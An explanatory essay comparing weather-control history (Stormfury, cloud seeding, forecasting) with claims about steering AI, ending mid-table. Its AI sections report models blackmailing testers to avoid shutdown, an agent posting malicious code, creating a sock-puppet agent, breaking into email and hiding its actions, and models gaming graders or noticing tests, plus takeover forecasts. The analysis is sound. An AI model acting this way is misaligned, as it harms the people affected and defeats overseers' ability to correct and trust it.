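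Chaos did harm the weather controllers in a less direct way. It is one reason Stormfury's scientists could not forecast what Debbie would do unseeded, and an accurate forecast could have served as the untreated copy they lacked. Hoffman and colleagues recommended testing weather modification against forecasts, starting with simple layered rain clouds. They thought hurricane forecasts might take another 10 to 20 years to become good enough for experiments to begin.

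## Did better forecasts ever lead to control?

Hurricane forecasts have improved greatly since Hoffman and colleagues made that estimate, but experiments on hurricanes have not resumed in the United States. In 2024 GAO looked for current American research or operational programmes to weaken hurricanes and found none.

### Seventy years of forecasting

Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015). Their scores, which run from 1981 to 2013, measure forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the same surface that Charney's team mapped on ENIAC. At each place they subtract the normal height from both the forecast height and the actual height, then calculate the correlation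 between the two sets of differences. Without the subtraction, a forecast could score well just by predicting that the Arctic will be cold. A score above 60 percent indicates a useful forecast, and a score above 80 percent a highly accurate one.

The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* gives a similar rate over a longer period, with one-week forecasts now about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980. When European governments set up a joint forecasting centre in 1976, skilful ten-day forecasts were "little more than a dream", according to *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, a history from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The centre achieved them in February 2010.

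Faster computers account for part of this. ENIAC's model had 304 points, while a global model in 2015 had about half a billion. But Bauer and colleagues found the largest gains in three areas:

- Better rules for processes too small for the grid, such as thunderclouds.
- Ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If they disagree widely, the forecaster knows not to trust any one of them.
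- Better estimates of the starting state. Forecasters run the model over several hours and adjust its start until the run fits the observations as closely as possible. The mathematics comes from control theory, but forecasters use it to steer the model towards the atmosphere.

Hurricane forecasts have improved too. The average error in 24-hour forecasts of a storm's position has fallen from more than 222 km when Stormfury began to around 93 km, according to Hugh Willoughby, who wrote the project's final evaluation and spoke to Ponsford for *What a US mission to control hurricanes taught us about deadly storms*.

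The newest gains come from AI models trained on past weather. The US National Hurricane Center began using them in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the forecast blends it uses to predict storms' tracks and strength. DeepMind reported in August 2026 that the model's three-day hurricane forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its five-day track forecasts were off by about 230 km, against 370 km for the European centre's ensemble, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026).

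The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model had also beaten the hurricane center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days, in the 2026 season up to 6 September. It only matched the official forecasts on strength, which is what Stormfury tried to change. The European centre's AI model was good at forecasting tracks in 2025 but worse at forecasting strength than a simple guess based on past storms.

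### What seeding adds

In *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council agreed with a 1964 panel that large operational programmes would be premature. The committee accepted that seeding changes clouds, but it found no convincing evidence that people could use it to change the weather predictably. It considered the clearing of cold fog at airports an established success, and it named winter clouds over mountains as a possible exception to its verdict on rain and snow.

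Cotton, Marler and colleagues (2004), replying for the Weather Modification Association, a body of practitioners, complained that the committee had been "extremely short" on those same winter clouds. The complaint had merit, because the best evidence for seeding since then has come from winter clouds.

That evidence comes from SNOWIE, an experiment over the mountains north of Boise, Idaho, in the winter of 2017. An aircraft released silver iodide along a path that produced a zigzag of seeded cloud, with unseeded cloud on either side. Natural snowfall doesn't form zigzags, so the pattern is evidence of the same kind as the shapes that the Cirrus crews cut in the 1940s. But the Idaho team also had radar and sensitive snow gauges, so they could follow the effect from the aircraft to snow on the ground, which nobody in Cirrus could do.

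Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, reported three cases:

| Minutes of seeding | Extra water (cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 120,000 |
| 86 | 240,000 |
| 24 | 340,000 |

The total of about 700,000 cubic metres would fill some 285 Olympic swimming pools, according to Hosansky's *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall* (2020). It is about a thousandth of what Langmuir credited to silver iodide in a single New Mexico storm. One flight added only about a tenth of a millimetre over roughly 900 square miles of mountains.

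These three cases are strong evidence that seeding can produce snow, but much weaker evidence that anyone can produce a chosen amount, because 24 minutes of seeding yielded more water than 86 minutes did. The effects were harder to detect in the other 18 of the 21 attempts, some of which may have failed. Little snow was falling naturally in the three cases, which made the extra snow easy to pick out, but they provide little evidence about seeding in heavier storms.

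Percentages are also misleading when natural snowfall is light. In GAO's example, seeding increases a storm's precipitation from 0.1 to 0.3 inches, a gain of 200 percent. The same amount of extra water would be a gain of only 20 percent in a storm that would have dropped 1 inch without seeding.

Longer studies have found small average effects. In Wyoming, 118 randomised cases gave an average increase of 3 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A study of North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018 also found an average increase of 3 percent, but seven of its nine comparisons were inconclusive.

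Orville's committee estimated in 1957 that seeding added 10 to 15 percent to precipitation in the western mountains. A 2018 WMO review cited by GAO put the possible gain from winter mountain clouds at 0 to 20 percent and could not explain why the estimates varied so much. It gave no range for summer clouds. Over those sixty years, scientists learned a lot about how seeding produces snow but became less certain how much snow it adds.

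### Who pays for seeding, and who bans it

Governments still pay for seeding despite this uncertainty. Utah approved $12 million in one-time funding in 2023 and $5 million a year after that. Local agencies in California spend $5 million to $7 million a year. China reportedly spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021, and Saudi Arabia more than $256 million in 2022 alone, though GAO did not check the foreign figures. Like the farmers of the 1950s, a water manager in a drought can reasonably pay for a modest chance of more snow.

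The people best placed to measure the results often have little reason to do it well. Under some contracts, operators only have to count the seeding runs they complete, and operators who evaluate their own work may want the contract renewed. Federal records are also patchy. According to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*, GAO (2026) found that operators may send inconsistent information or fail to report, and that NOAA was not fully meeting its duty to maintain and share the reports.

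Tennessee banned cloud seeding in 2024, and between January 2023 and mid-December 2024 legislators introduced similar bills in at least nine other states, including Texas, where local water districts and counties pay for seeding. Weak evidence makes these disputes harder to settle. When a farmer's fields flood after a seeding flight, neither the farmer nor the operator can show whether the flight was responsible. Better evidence might not end the disputes, though, since some opponents confuse seeding with attempts to change the whole climate.

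Using the weather as a weapon is a separate matter. According to Ponsford, American aircraft dropped 47,409 canisters of seeding material over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos during the Vietnam War. The United States has since ratified a UN convention that has banned hostile weather modification since 1978.

Japan has a more ambitious goal than extra snow. Its Moonshot research programme is looking for ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to Ueyama and colleagues, and GAO reported in 2024 that Japan was also studying whether typhoons could be weakened. The hard part is still how to intervene, and researchers in Japan do not yet agree on which property of the air to change. Ueyama and colleagues assume that equipment would operate over empty stretches of ocean, and they rule out drying the air there because the sea would replace the moisture too quickly. In Sawada's simulation,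 however, the controller weakened the cyclone by drying air over the sea.

### What forecasts gave people instead

Nobody can move a hurricane, but people can get out of its way if they know where it is going. If officials warned everyone within one average 24-hour forecast error on either side of the predicted landfall, they would have to warn about 440 km of coast with the error of the early 1960s, but only about 190 km with the recent error. Far fewer people would leave home unnecessarily.

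Forecasts also help people decide when protection is worth the cost. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average when the chance of that loss is greater than C/L. A shopkeeper who can prevent $20,000 of damage by spending $1,000 to board up the windows should do so when the chance of damage is above 5 percent. Without a forecast, the chance on any given day of the season might be 1 percent, and boarding up would never pay. If a forecast picks out the few days when the chance is 30 percent, boarding up on those days is worth the money.

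The benefit of a warning depends on whether it identifies the right place. In October 2026, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin, according to Meszaros in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

A more accurate forecast isn't always more useful, however. Lowry explains that human forecasters accept slightly larger errors to avoid changing their predictions sharply every six hours, because officials struggle to plan a large evacuation around a forecast that jumps around. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than its competitors, but its early forecasts shifted erratically.

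Builders and insurers need to know how often severe storms strike a place, rather than which day the next one will arrive. If the chance of a destructive storm is 1 percent a year, a house that stands for 50 years has about a 40 percent chance of being hit by at least one, which may justify a stronger roof. An insurer who expects to lose $300,000 in such a storm has to charge at least $3,000 a year. These calculations depend mainly on records of past storms, so daily forecasts deserve less credit for them.

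The lightning rod is an older example of protection without control. The National Academies called rods exceptionally effective at protecting property, but found no accepted evidence that anyone can suppress or redirect lightning by intervening in the atmosphere.

Bauer and colleagues judged that the benefits of forecasts far outweigh the cost of the research, computers and satellites they require. In 1954, Orville had expected computers to bring this kind of benefit.

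### Is the gap closing?

The gap between simulating hurricanes and controlling them has widened, because forecasts have improved while the means of changing a storm have not. Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was making its model open source, so many more researchers can now use it to look for places where a small push might matter. But the model learned from storms that nobody had successfully steered. Its record on those storms is good evidence that it can predict what a hurricane will do if left alone, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effect of a push.

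The gap has narrowed a little for winter mountain clouds, partly because of better forecasts. The National Academies wrote that the best test of any weather modification is to compare the result with a prediction of what would have happened without it. They warned that such predictions are difficult, because the processes that make rain hard to forecast also make seeded clouds hard to understand. Most of the apparent gain in Israel's last trial disappeared when the results were compared in this way, so better forecasting helped to end a seeding programme.

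Attempts to control the weather have probably helped forecasting more than forecasting has helped control. Stormfury's flights improved hurricane models, and its P-3 aircraft still fly into storms. Swiss researchers now seed clouds purely to learn how ice grows. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes flying a drone with a burning flare into winter cloud and measuring the crystals that formed 4 to 10 minutes downwind. The researchers varied the distance between the drone and their instruments to see how large the crystals grew in a given time.

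### Was control impossible, or did people stop trying?

Two veterans of Stormfury disagree about whether NOAA was right to stop trying to modify hurricanes. Joe Golden, who joined the project in 1964, told Ponsford that NOAA "gave up too soon". After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, he worked on a government programme called HAMP, which planned to seed storms with tiny particles of salt instead of silver iodide. In computer simulations, both the strength and the path of hurricanes changed, which Golden found very encouraging, but the money ran out before any field experiments. Willoughby thinks NOAA was right to stop, because "the science didn't work out".

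Golden is right that the absence of control proves less than it seems to. Nobody in the United States has seeded a hurricane since 1971, so most of the seventy years since the first computer forecasts have passed without an attempt. Federal funding for all weather modification was about $68 million in 1978 (in 2024 dollars), and the government cut it in the 1980s after inconclusive results.

Fear of blame also limited Stormfury's attempts. In 1965 the project's leaders waited for permission to seed Hurricane Betsy, whose eye was 50 miles outside the approved area. They called off the seeding, and Betsy then made a loop and struck just south of Miami. If they had seeded it, they would have had great difficulty persuading Floridians that the turn was natural. Today's forecasts would make it easier to argue that, at least when they predict the turn before the aircraft take off.

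But Willoughby has the better explanation for why control failed. Stormfury's case for seeding failed because hurricanes held too little supercooled water, which a larger budget would not have changed. China's reported spending averages around $250 million a year, more than three times the American figure for 1978, and has not brought large-scale control. Its government announced in 2020 that it would be able to modify the weather over half the country by 2025, but that target specifies only the area seeding can reach, not how much it can change the weather there.

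None of this makes control impossible in principle. Airports can clear cold fog because a small amount of seeding material is enough to freeze a shallow layer of supercooled droplets. People can also affect the atmosphere on a very large scale. The National Academies found ample evidence that they have accidentally changed the global climate through greenhouse gases, though this took the emissions of whole economies and nobody chose the results.

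Weather control therefore failed mostly because the means of changing the weather were too weak, and few people have looked for stronger ones because investment has been low. It is still unknown whether salt particles would work better than silver iodide. Golden's plan for finding out was sensible, because HAMP would have started with lines of ordinary cloud before anyone flew near a hurricane.

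## Which claims about steering AI resemble the claims made for weather control?

Langmuir in 1948 and Orville in 1954 both gave dates for weather control. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI similarly aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years.

Whether a claim about steering AI resembles the weather claims depends on the argument behind it, not only on whether it gives a date. The weather optimists argued in different ways. Von Neumann and Zworykin expected prediction to show people where to push the atmosphere, while Langmuir and Orville argued from the early successes of cloud seeding. Several prominent people in AI argue from success with today's models to success with much stronger ones, but hardly anyone argues straight from prediction to steering.

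Discussions of AI often run four claims together:

1. People can forecast how capable future models will be.
2. People can read a model's inner workings.
3. People can steer today's models.
4. People will be able to steer much stronger ones.

Weather research had a counterpart to each: computer forecasts, measurements of water and ice inside clouds, the shapes that the Cirrus crews cut in clouds, and the promised control of hurricanes. Researchers achieved the first three but not the fourth.

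### Forecasts that worried the forecasters

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that "the scaling laws delivered on their promise." Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it. Their success did not reassure Clark, who recalled telling Anthropic's chief executive, "I am worried that you continue to be right."

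In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that capabilities were still growing exponentially and that alignment was improving, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems drive their own improvement. He thinks the situation calls for "extreme caution".

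None of the three infers that people will be able to steer the models it forecasts. Their concern is that capability may grow faster than control. Von Neumann, by contrast, was worried because he expected people to gain control of the climate and misuse it.

These forecasts would not be much use for steering anyway. They show how capable a model will be but not what it will do, just as a forecast of a busy hurricane season doesn't show where the storms will land.

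### Reading the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) suggested that a satisfying explanation might take decades. The writer Kaj Sotala replied in December 2023 that he expected "a pretty rigorous theory and toolkit" in less than ten years, which could explain why a model wrote "apple" rather than "banana". They disagreed about how soon people could understand a network, which is a separate matter from steering it.

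The leading laboratories do not appear to promise that interpretability alone will make models safe to deploy. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave it the supporting role of automatically searching trained models for "problematic internals". Anthropic has used it for measurement. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes examining a model's internals to estimate how much its behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

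Pachocki doubts that such work will produce full understanding soon. He compares it to neuroscience, where researchers discover small mechanisms while the action of the whole "evades a description we can fully understand". He still wants to build monitors with direct access to a network's internals, which is reasonable because a partial reading can catch some problems.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares expects people to learn how to make networks more capable before they learn how to align them, because anyone who looks inside will notice inefficiencies to fix. He offers no evidence about which will come first. But Pachocki reports that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI, so it may be hard to get the safety benefits of understanding networks without also making them more capable.

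### Steering today's models

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes the clearest case for the third claim. In January 2026 he wrote that "simple interventions are very effective at steering the model towards more aligned behavior". Most of the heavily trained models of early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example answers, practice scenarios and data for scoring the model's attempts. He reports that this kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's new models from September 2025 onward.

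This claim does not depend on forecasting or on interpreting the network. Leike's colleagues changed the training and the behaviour changed, much as the Cirrus crews dropped dry ice and a gap opened in the cloud. They also have far more power to change their models than Stormfury had to change hurricanes. Leike says it would be "pretty easy" to turn Claude, Anthropic's model, into an evil version that was just as capable. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger likewise calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

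But control has to be reliable, and Leike has weaker evidence of reliability. His main measure uses one AI model to try to elicit misbehavior from another and a third to judge the result. He considers it the best measure available, but very imperfect.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case from outside Anthropic in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer resisted, the agent created a second agent to pose as a user and argue for the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This case shows that success on one family of tests may not carry over to a new situation, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

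Pachocki describes a similar problem with OpenAI's agents. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned from training in other settings. So developers greatly influence today's models and can control them in many situations, but not all.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

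Of the claims that set a deadline, the July 2023 announcement most closely resembles the weather promises. In it, Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever admitted that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". Those techniques depend on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than they are.

They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To align this first researcher, they would need to:

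- train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network;
- deliberately train some misaligned models, to find out whether these methods would catch them.

OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It said it was optimistic because ideas had shown promise in "preliminary experiments", measures of progress were becoming more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It was in a hurry because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, but it did not give that forecast as a reason to expect success.

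OpenAI therefore reasoned more like Langmuir than like von Neumann, going from early small-scale results to a much larger goal with a deadline. But it was much more careful than Langmuir, who had been almost certain after a single hurricane. OpenAI said that it might fail, and it counted the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). In August, Fortune (2024) reported eight later departures and quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites sources who said the company never delivered the promised share.

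The end of the team is poor evidence about whether the problem can be solved, because a project that never gets its resources hasn't properly tested its idea. Golden made the same complaint about hurricane modification. The end of another OpenAI group, the mission alignment team, is even weaker evidence. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission and moved its seven members to other teams in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

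The deadline falls in July 2027. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Is AI "easy to control"?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a bolder case in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued that developers have much more power over an AI system than parents have over a child. Developers can choose everything the system sees, reset its memory, repeat an experiment exactly and change its weights directly.

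Pope and Belrose called AI systems "white boxes" because training adjusts their weights directly. The phrase caused a good deal of confusion. Soares took it as a claim about understanding and objected that having the weights is very different from knowing what they do. Pope replied that the point had almost nothing to do with interpretability, since training works "even if the person using the optimizers has no idea" how the network functions.

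Pope is right that control does not always require understanding, as the thermostat shows. His argument is very unlike von Neumann's because it does not require anyone to predict what the system would do if left alone.

But a thermostat works because its sensor measures what the household cares about. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks asked what would happen if developers reward a model whenever someone presses a thumbs-up button. If button presses and user satisfaction always coincide in training, the model may learn to pursue either one. A model that pursues presses could get more of them by deceiving the user, just as someone paid to keep a barometer's needle high could push it up by hand.

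Pope and Belrose expected models to learn human values easily, and so to become aligned before they became dangerous. Soares agreed that a capable model would know what people want, but doubted that it would care. More recent evidence supports the claim that human values are easy to learn. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says models get a fairly innate grasp of human values from training on human text. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. But the agent on GitHub hid its actions from the maintainer, so it apparently recognised that a person would object and acted anyway.

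The essay relies on AIs to help control systems much smarter than people. "Each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation," Pope and Belrose wrote, and they thought the process could continue indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this works if each generation can align the next. He thought it may fail if people can only contain each new generation with monitoring and safeguards, because the models might misbehave once their work became too hard to check.

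If each handover in the chain has a 99 percent chance of success, ten in a row will succeed about 90 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, that falls to about 60 percent. These figures assume that nobody can repair a failed handover. The odds are much better if people can notice a failure and go back, so the argument depends on whether failures will be visible.

This part of the essay has the same form as Langmuir's and Orville's claims, because it extends a method that works on present systems to much more powerful ones. Orville expected seeding to keep up its early pace for forty years. Pope and Belrose had a better mechanism than Orville, but they had no trial of the chain at the levels of capability where it matters most.

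Byrnes also objected that future systems might keep learning after release, so an experiment on today's version might not apply to next year's. Belrose answered that developers can include this learning in their experiments. That is a good reply for changes over days, but a weaker one for changes over years in situations nobody tested. Byrnes's other objection was that competition could lead someone to build a dangerous system even if a safe method existed. Technical evidence can't settle this objection, because it is about whether people would use the safe method.

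### Handing the problem to the machines

The plan to build an automated researcher continued after OpenAI's team broke up. Leike now argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and he thought such a researcher was "in sight".

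This is the argument for the fourth claim that most resembles von Neumann's. Von Neumann thought better computers would help people learn how to control the weather, and Leike thinks better models will work out how to control their successors. Both arguments for control rest partly on the expected growth of a technology. But Leike also has evidence that models can already do some of the work, and he doesn't assume the rest will follow. He calls the alignment of superhuman models "an unsolved problem", and says his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks where good work is hard to define.

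Anthropic tried the idea in 2026 on a small version of the problem. A weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (student's full ability − teacher's result)

In seven days, two human researchers closed 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's potential score. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scores 60 on a test and the student could reach 80, those shares mean scores of 64.6 and 79.4. But the results vanished in production, according to The Decoder. Like the failed repetition of FACE in Florida, this gives more reason to doubt the particular result than the whole approach.

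A reader of Leike's essay pointed out another difficulty, that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 copies each assess a piece of research and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average verdict is only as reliable as that of about two independent assessors (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2). Langmuir overlooked this kind of correlation when he treated hundreds of rain gauges under one storm as separate evidence.

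### Can anyone prove that steering is impossible?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the effort to steer AI is hopeless. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article published in Scientific American in early 2025, he argues that nobody can ever verify that a model is aligned. He compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Until that date, both rules fit every observation, so no test can tell them apart. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

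The logic is sound, but it would also rule out predictions we reasonably rely on. Every bridge that has stood until today also fits the rule "stand until next Tuesday, then collapse". Engineers rely on bridges anyway, because they know what holds them up and have no reason to expect it to change on Tuesday. Arvan proposes deterring AI systems with police, armies and social pressure, which has the same problem. If we can't predict how a model will act from any amount of past behaviour, we also can't conclude that deterrence will keep working because it worked last year.

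Arvan also dismisses interpretability because researchers can observe a model in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. But reading a mechanism can reveal what a system would do in situations nobody has observed. A programmer who finds a date check in ordinary software, for example, doesn't have to wait for the date to learn what the program will do. Nobody can yet read a large network that well, so this argument counters only the claim that interpretability can never work. It does not show that present methods are adequate.

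A more modest version of his argument is much stronger. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The tests are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. That inference holds only if the tests resemble real use. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it real power over people, and *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a warning that models can become aware of being tested.

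Some researchers argue more broadly that neural networks are among the complex systems that resist control. In such systems many parts interact and adapt, so an intervention often has unwanted effects. For example, a road built to relieve congestion can attract more drivers, and a predator brought into a park to eat an invasive species can eat the native ones too. Neural networks also often learn the same function in several places, so changing it in one place may have little effect.

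These examples mostly describe a single attempt, whereas developers can measure what went wrong and try again. Complexity alone doesn't determine whether a system can be controlled, and it was not the main reason Stormfury failed. The argument from complexity is most useful when it identifies a specific way a system responds to pressure. For instance, a model trained first under careless graders may learn to fool them, then get better at it as the grading improves. The lesson for developers is to start with the best oversight they can get, and this is compatible with eventual success.

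### A warning with a date

The boldest recent prediction about control over AI is pessimistic. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting high scores rather than for helping people.

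In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of a takeover in that time nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

That last judgement is less gloomy than it may sound, because three independent approaches with a 40 percent chance each would give a 78 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). But the approaches may well share a weakness, such as relying on graders that a clever model can fool, and then the chance that at least one works would be much lower. Christiano, too, hopes that AI systems will find the answer as they improve.

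His warning reaches the opposite conclusion from the weather promises, and he knows the field better than Langmuir or von Neumann knew meteorology. But the warning still depends on expert judgement about systems that nobody has built, and it will be hard to check. If someone thought a 10 percent risk of takeover and no risk were equally likely, a year without a takeover should lower their confidence in the 10 percent figure only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

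## Does being able to predict or read a neural network make it steerable?

Nobody can yet test whether people will be able to steer superintelligence, but researchers can test whether forecasting existing models or reading their internals helps to steer them. Forecasts of a model's error have helped little. Findings about its internals have sometimes helped a lot, though less often than one might expect from how well researchers can read them.

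### What a scaling law forecasts

The basic scaling law in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

L(C) = L∞ + A / Cᵅ

Here L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text from outside its training data. C can be the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power. L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how large C gets, and A and α come from fitting the formula to earlier training runs. The exponent α is often small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes only 11 percent of the loss above L∞, and removing half of it takes about a million times as much computing power.

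*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) combines model size and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are fitted constants. If D₀/D is much larger than the other term, a bigger model barely helps, and developers gain more by collecting more text.

Developers can use such formulas to choose a model size and amount of data that will reach a target loss. Here prediction gives them control, but only over the loss, which is a poor guide to behaviour.

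One reason is that the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Suppose one word in a million decides whether a model refuses a dangerous request. If the model's probability of the right word there falls from 0.9 to 0.1, it will usually comply, but the average loss rises by only about 0.000002.

Even scores on ordinary tests are hard to forecast from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, but those capabilities can still be hard to predict.

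Later training makes the loss even less informative. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions or suit people's preferences can change its performance substantially, even when the computing power used in the first stage of training stays the same. Developers could train the same first-stage model to tutor users patiently or to insult them.

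### Finding a fact and changing it

Reading a network's internals gives far more detail than a single number. If researchers could find where a network stores a fact, that would seem to be the place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. Its 28 layers process the text one after another. The researchers located each fact by a method called causal tracing:

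1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle". In one example this was 0.92.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the probability returns. If most of it does, those layers carry the fact.

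They then changed each fact with ROME, a method that alters the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Edits did not score higher at layers with stronger tracing results, although they should have if the best place to change a fact is the place that holds it. The correlation was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

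These numbers may understate the usefulness of causal tracing a little, because ROME's edits at layer 6 scored 99 percent on average and left few failures to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in results on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

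The researchers suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute, much as an engineer can shut off a town's water at many points between the reservoir and the tap. Unlike Stormfury's seeding, nearly all of these edits worked. The researchers could control the models' answers, but knowing where the facts were did not help them control the answers better. The study covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

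A successful edit may also change less than it seems to. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes an edit that made a model name Germany instead of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, "South" became the model's top candidate for the next word at layer 42. Afterwards, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The model gave the intended answer, but by a different route than it had used for the original fact. This is only one example, but it is a reason to check an edited model on related questions too.

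Later research on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) has produced mixed results. In a controlled experiment in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers could accurately identify where they had planted information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. But *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and fact editing report much better results from locating the relevant weights than from choosing weights at random. Its explanation is that the parts of a network that hold facts tend to stay the same during further training, so earlier findings about where those facts are stored remain accurate.

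### Reading a concept and pushing on it

Developers also want to change broader things than facts, such as a model's honesty. At any layer, a network's activations are a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can steer the network by adding another list, v, known as a steering vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the push. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations for texts that show a concept and subtracting the average for texts that do not. They can also use v to read the concept, because activations that lie far along v suggest that it is present.

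Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for reading and steering at two layers in each of two small Gemma models from Google, with 500 concepts for each layer. For reading, they measured how well each method distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it. For steering, they pushed the model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it carried out ordinary instructions. Another AI model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these marks, which is low if any one of them is low.

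| Method | Reading (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
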